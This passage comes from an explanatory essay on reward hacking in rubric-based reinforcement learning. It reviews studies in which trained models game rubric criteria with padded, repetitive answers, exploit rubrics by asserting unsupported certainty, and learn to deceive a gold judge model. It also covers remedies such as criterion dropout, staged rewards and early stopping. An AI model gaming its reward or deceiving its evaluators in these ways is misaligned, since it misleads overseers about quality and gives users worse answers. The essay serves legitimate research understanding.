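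The team trained some models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult requests from HealthBench. It trained others on science questions and tested them on 368 research questions from ResearchQA that weren't in the training data.

In medicine, the scores that Claude and GPT-4o-mini gave the largest model rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

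A model can learn to meet some of the criteria without learning any medicine. One rubric, about the age at which children tend to get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation), has sixteen criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge in medicine, all three models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. The most common mistakes were passing an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement and passing one that was merely on the right topic. In the earlier rubric for the job question, such a judge might accept a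 brief mention of savings as asking about "savings, dependants and other offers". With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a more accurate judge can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

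The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for including something. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer can ramble or mislead. The invented job rubric has the same bias and gives 3.7 of its 4.6 points for things to include. A long answer that included them all could score well and still be no use to someone who has to decide by Friday.

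### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave a new random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All sixteen answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Tests use the full rubric.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. One gets its lead from a trick that satisfies a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2 points, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. The reward for the trick is therefore noisier, which should slow its spread. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

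The table shows results for the largest model, as percentages, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Claude's best score | Claude's late score | Late gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

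Dropout closed about a twentieth of the gap in medicine and a fifth in science. It left the best scores almost unchanged, so its main benefit was a gentler decline. Even so, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none. A rival method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the answers also did worse than dropping none, perhaps because the model is learning to game those criteria.

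Repetition in the rubrics weakens the method. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. The team therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised Claude's late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

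### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in rubrics before any training. They wrote 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion the supplied documents can't support. An honest answer has to explain that they can't. One task asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital.

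For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest answer prepared beforehand. Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the designed answer scores at least as well as the honest one and breaks the task's written standard of honesty. Claude Opus 5 checks whether the answer breaks that standard. In the ivermectin case, one rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The designed answer scored 100 out of 100 and the honest one 36.

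On 150 of the tasks, this happened to between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 tasks the team selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the written standard of honesty were never exploited on those 45 tasks. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49%.

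No model trained on these rubrics, and the attacker could read them, which a model in training normally can't. The rates therefore show how often a loophole exists, not how often a model would find it in training. Still, people often ask advisers for certainty that the evidence can't support. For example, someone may ask whether they will be happier if they resign, and the version of the job rubric that requires "a clear recommendation" would give a higher score to an adviser who pretends to know.

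### Who decides that quality fell?

These studies report that a score rose while quality fell, but for advice and long answers they measured quality by another model's ratings. AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result was also a proxy, and search could lead it into positions that the forecast overrated, but the actual result then corrected the forecast. Advice and long answers have no such result to show which of two judge models is right when they disagree.

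Yang and colleagues argue from the shape of the curves, because a judge that always scores ten points too low would lower the whole curve but couldn't turn a rise into a fall. They accept that this doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the answers change. If Claude marked long answers down more than people do, its score would also fall as the answers got longer.

A panel of judge models helps less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models count for about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, the standard formula implies that a panel of three counts for about 1.6. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three judges agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as humans agree with one another. But the judges and humans may not agree as well on the unusual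 answers that training produces.

The verdict can also depend heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the designed answers and their grades fixed, and changed only the model that checked for dishonesty. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two flagged every answer that Claude flagged, so the three models differed in how strict they were. But all three used the same written standards, so any mistakes in those would affect them all.

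An independent judge can also completely miss a fall in quality. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), smaller judges learned to imitate a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the gold judge. When the small judges graded without reasoning first, the training score rose and the gold score fell, as usual. When they reasoned first, both scores rose. The researchers read the answers and found that the model being trained had learned to deceive the gold judge. That model was a small Llama, yet the same answers won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing test that GPT-4.1 judged.

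Tasks with right answers give the firmest evidence that quality can fall, because comparing 0.6% with 85.6% doesn't require a second judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended answers by planting known biases in the judge, so that researchers know in advance which fault a model might exploit. These experiments make it likely that the falls in medicine and science are real, but they don't establish how large the falls are.

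Taste may also account for part of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model gained completeness but lost conciseness, so a reader who wants a thorough answer and one who wants a short answer could reasonably disagree about it. The loss in factual correctness is harder to explain by taste.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports one encouraging result from human readers, for a four-billion-parameter model trained on rubrics for fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original model, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, while random choices would have produced 25% agreement. So a rubric can improve stories by human standards. But a comparison with the original model can't show whether stopping training earlier would have produced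 better stories.

### The builders' replies

Most proposals from people who build scores aim to keep the score ahead of the model. Chen and colleagues describe the field's shift from fixed rubrics to criteria that change with the model. Dropout is the simplest version, but it only reshuffles existing criteria, and its modest results suggest that new ones are needed. Mahmoud and colleagues propose criteria that penalise specific faults, and rubrics that developers revise during training, but they tested neither. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, performance collapsed after a model had written its own rubrics for too many rounds, which suggests that the revisions need to come from outside the model.

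Comparing answers in pairs doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one, they again produced a small model that outscored much stronger ones on the same test. Methods that learn directly from compared pairs also showed the rise and fall.

Mechanical checks offer more protection, depending on whether they tend to reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unexpected format. That mostly slows learning without giving the model anything to exploit. Software tests are more vulnerable. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. When the task is giving advice about a job, little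 can be checked mechanically beyond the length of the answer and perhaps whether it states the notice period correctly, so most of the score would still come from a judge.

A fourth reply is that one number per answer wastes most of what a judge has noticed. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, tested this on a 124-billion-parameter model that writes small interactive web applications. The reward has stages:

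- An application with an invalid format or faulty code earns 0.
- One that is valid but fails when it runs earns 0.1.
- One that runs earns 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P), where P adds up the penalties for unmet criteria.

The judge also identifies the lines of code that probably caused each fault. If the application did worse than its group's average, training pushes up to three times as hard against those lines. If it did better, training reinforces the rest of the code slightly more than the faulty lines. The table shows the share of applications that passed a benchmark called MiniAppBench.

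| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 for meeting every criterion, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Staged reward | 33.00% |
| Staged reward and located faults, always pushing against the faulty lines | 37.00% |
| Staged reward and located faults, taking the group comparison into account | 41.25% |

The model learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because so few applications met every criterion. Locating the faults helped more than the stages did. A judge could perhaps do the same for advice, by pointing to the sentence that ignores a spouse's dependence on the salary. But readers can disagree about whether a sentence is tactless or honest, whereas a button either works or doesn't. Jin and colleagues also didn't track an independent score during training, so their results show that models learn faster from richer feedback,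 not that such feedback is harder to exploit. If the judge is wrong about what makes a sentence good, the model may learn that mistake sooner from precise feedback.

The best-supported reply is to stop in time. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, the model at its best scored 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science. The late scores with half the criteria dropped were 30.1% and 57.4%, so stopping at the peak would have been slightly better in medicine and much better in science. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, since the training score never turns down. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it:

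Δ = average of [log p(answer given the question) − log p(answer given the question and the rubric)]

Δ is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ and the three-judge score had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the three-judge score also uses the rubric, so Δ can't be used to detect anything the rubric leaves out.

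Stopping training early also limits what a model can learn from the score. AlphaZero could train through 44 million games of chess because winning remained the aim throughout. Yang and colleagues' medical model had learned all it usefully could from its rubrics by step 240. To improve a model beyond that point, a developer needs new comparisons, new criteria or a better judge, so a built score has to be replaced repeatedly.

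### A longer run with human readers

Most of the doubt about these studies comes from the lack of human judgment of the final results. Researchers could train one model on rubrics for several times as long as usual, save a copy every few hundred steps, and ask experts to compare the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which. A second group could repeat the comparison using the best available repairs.

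The case for building a score would be much stronger if experts still preferred each later copy to the one before, or if quality levelled off without falling. It would be weaker if experts saw a decline that every judge model missed, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because developers would have no cheap way to tell when to stop training.

Silver and Sutton's view could be tested by comparing a rubric with a measured result. Two copies of an AI fitness coach would train for equally long, one on a rubric and the other on its users' heart rates, while doctors examined both groups of users at intervals. The results would support their view if health kept improving under the heart-rate reward after it had stopped improving under the rubric. They would weaken it if the second coach learned to lower the readings without improving health, for example by advising users to take them after a nap.

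A decline that all the experts recognised would count against people who doubt that there is a single score, because it would show that the experts share a standard. Their position would be stronger if the experts disagreed about the later copies, with some preferring the long, complete answers and others the short ones, and each group stayed sure of its choice after checking the facts.
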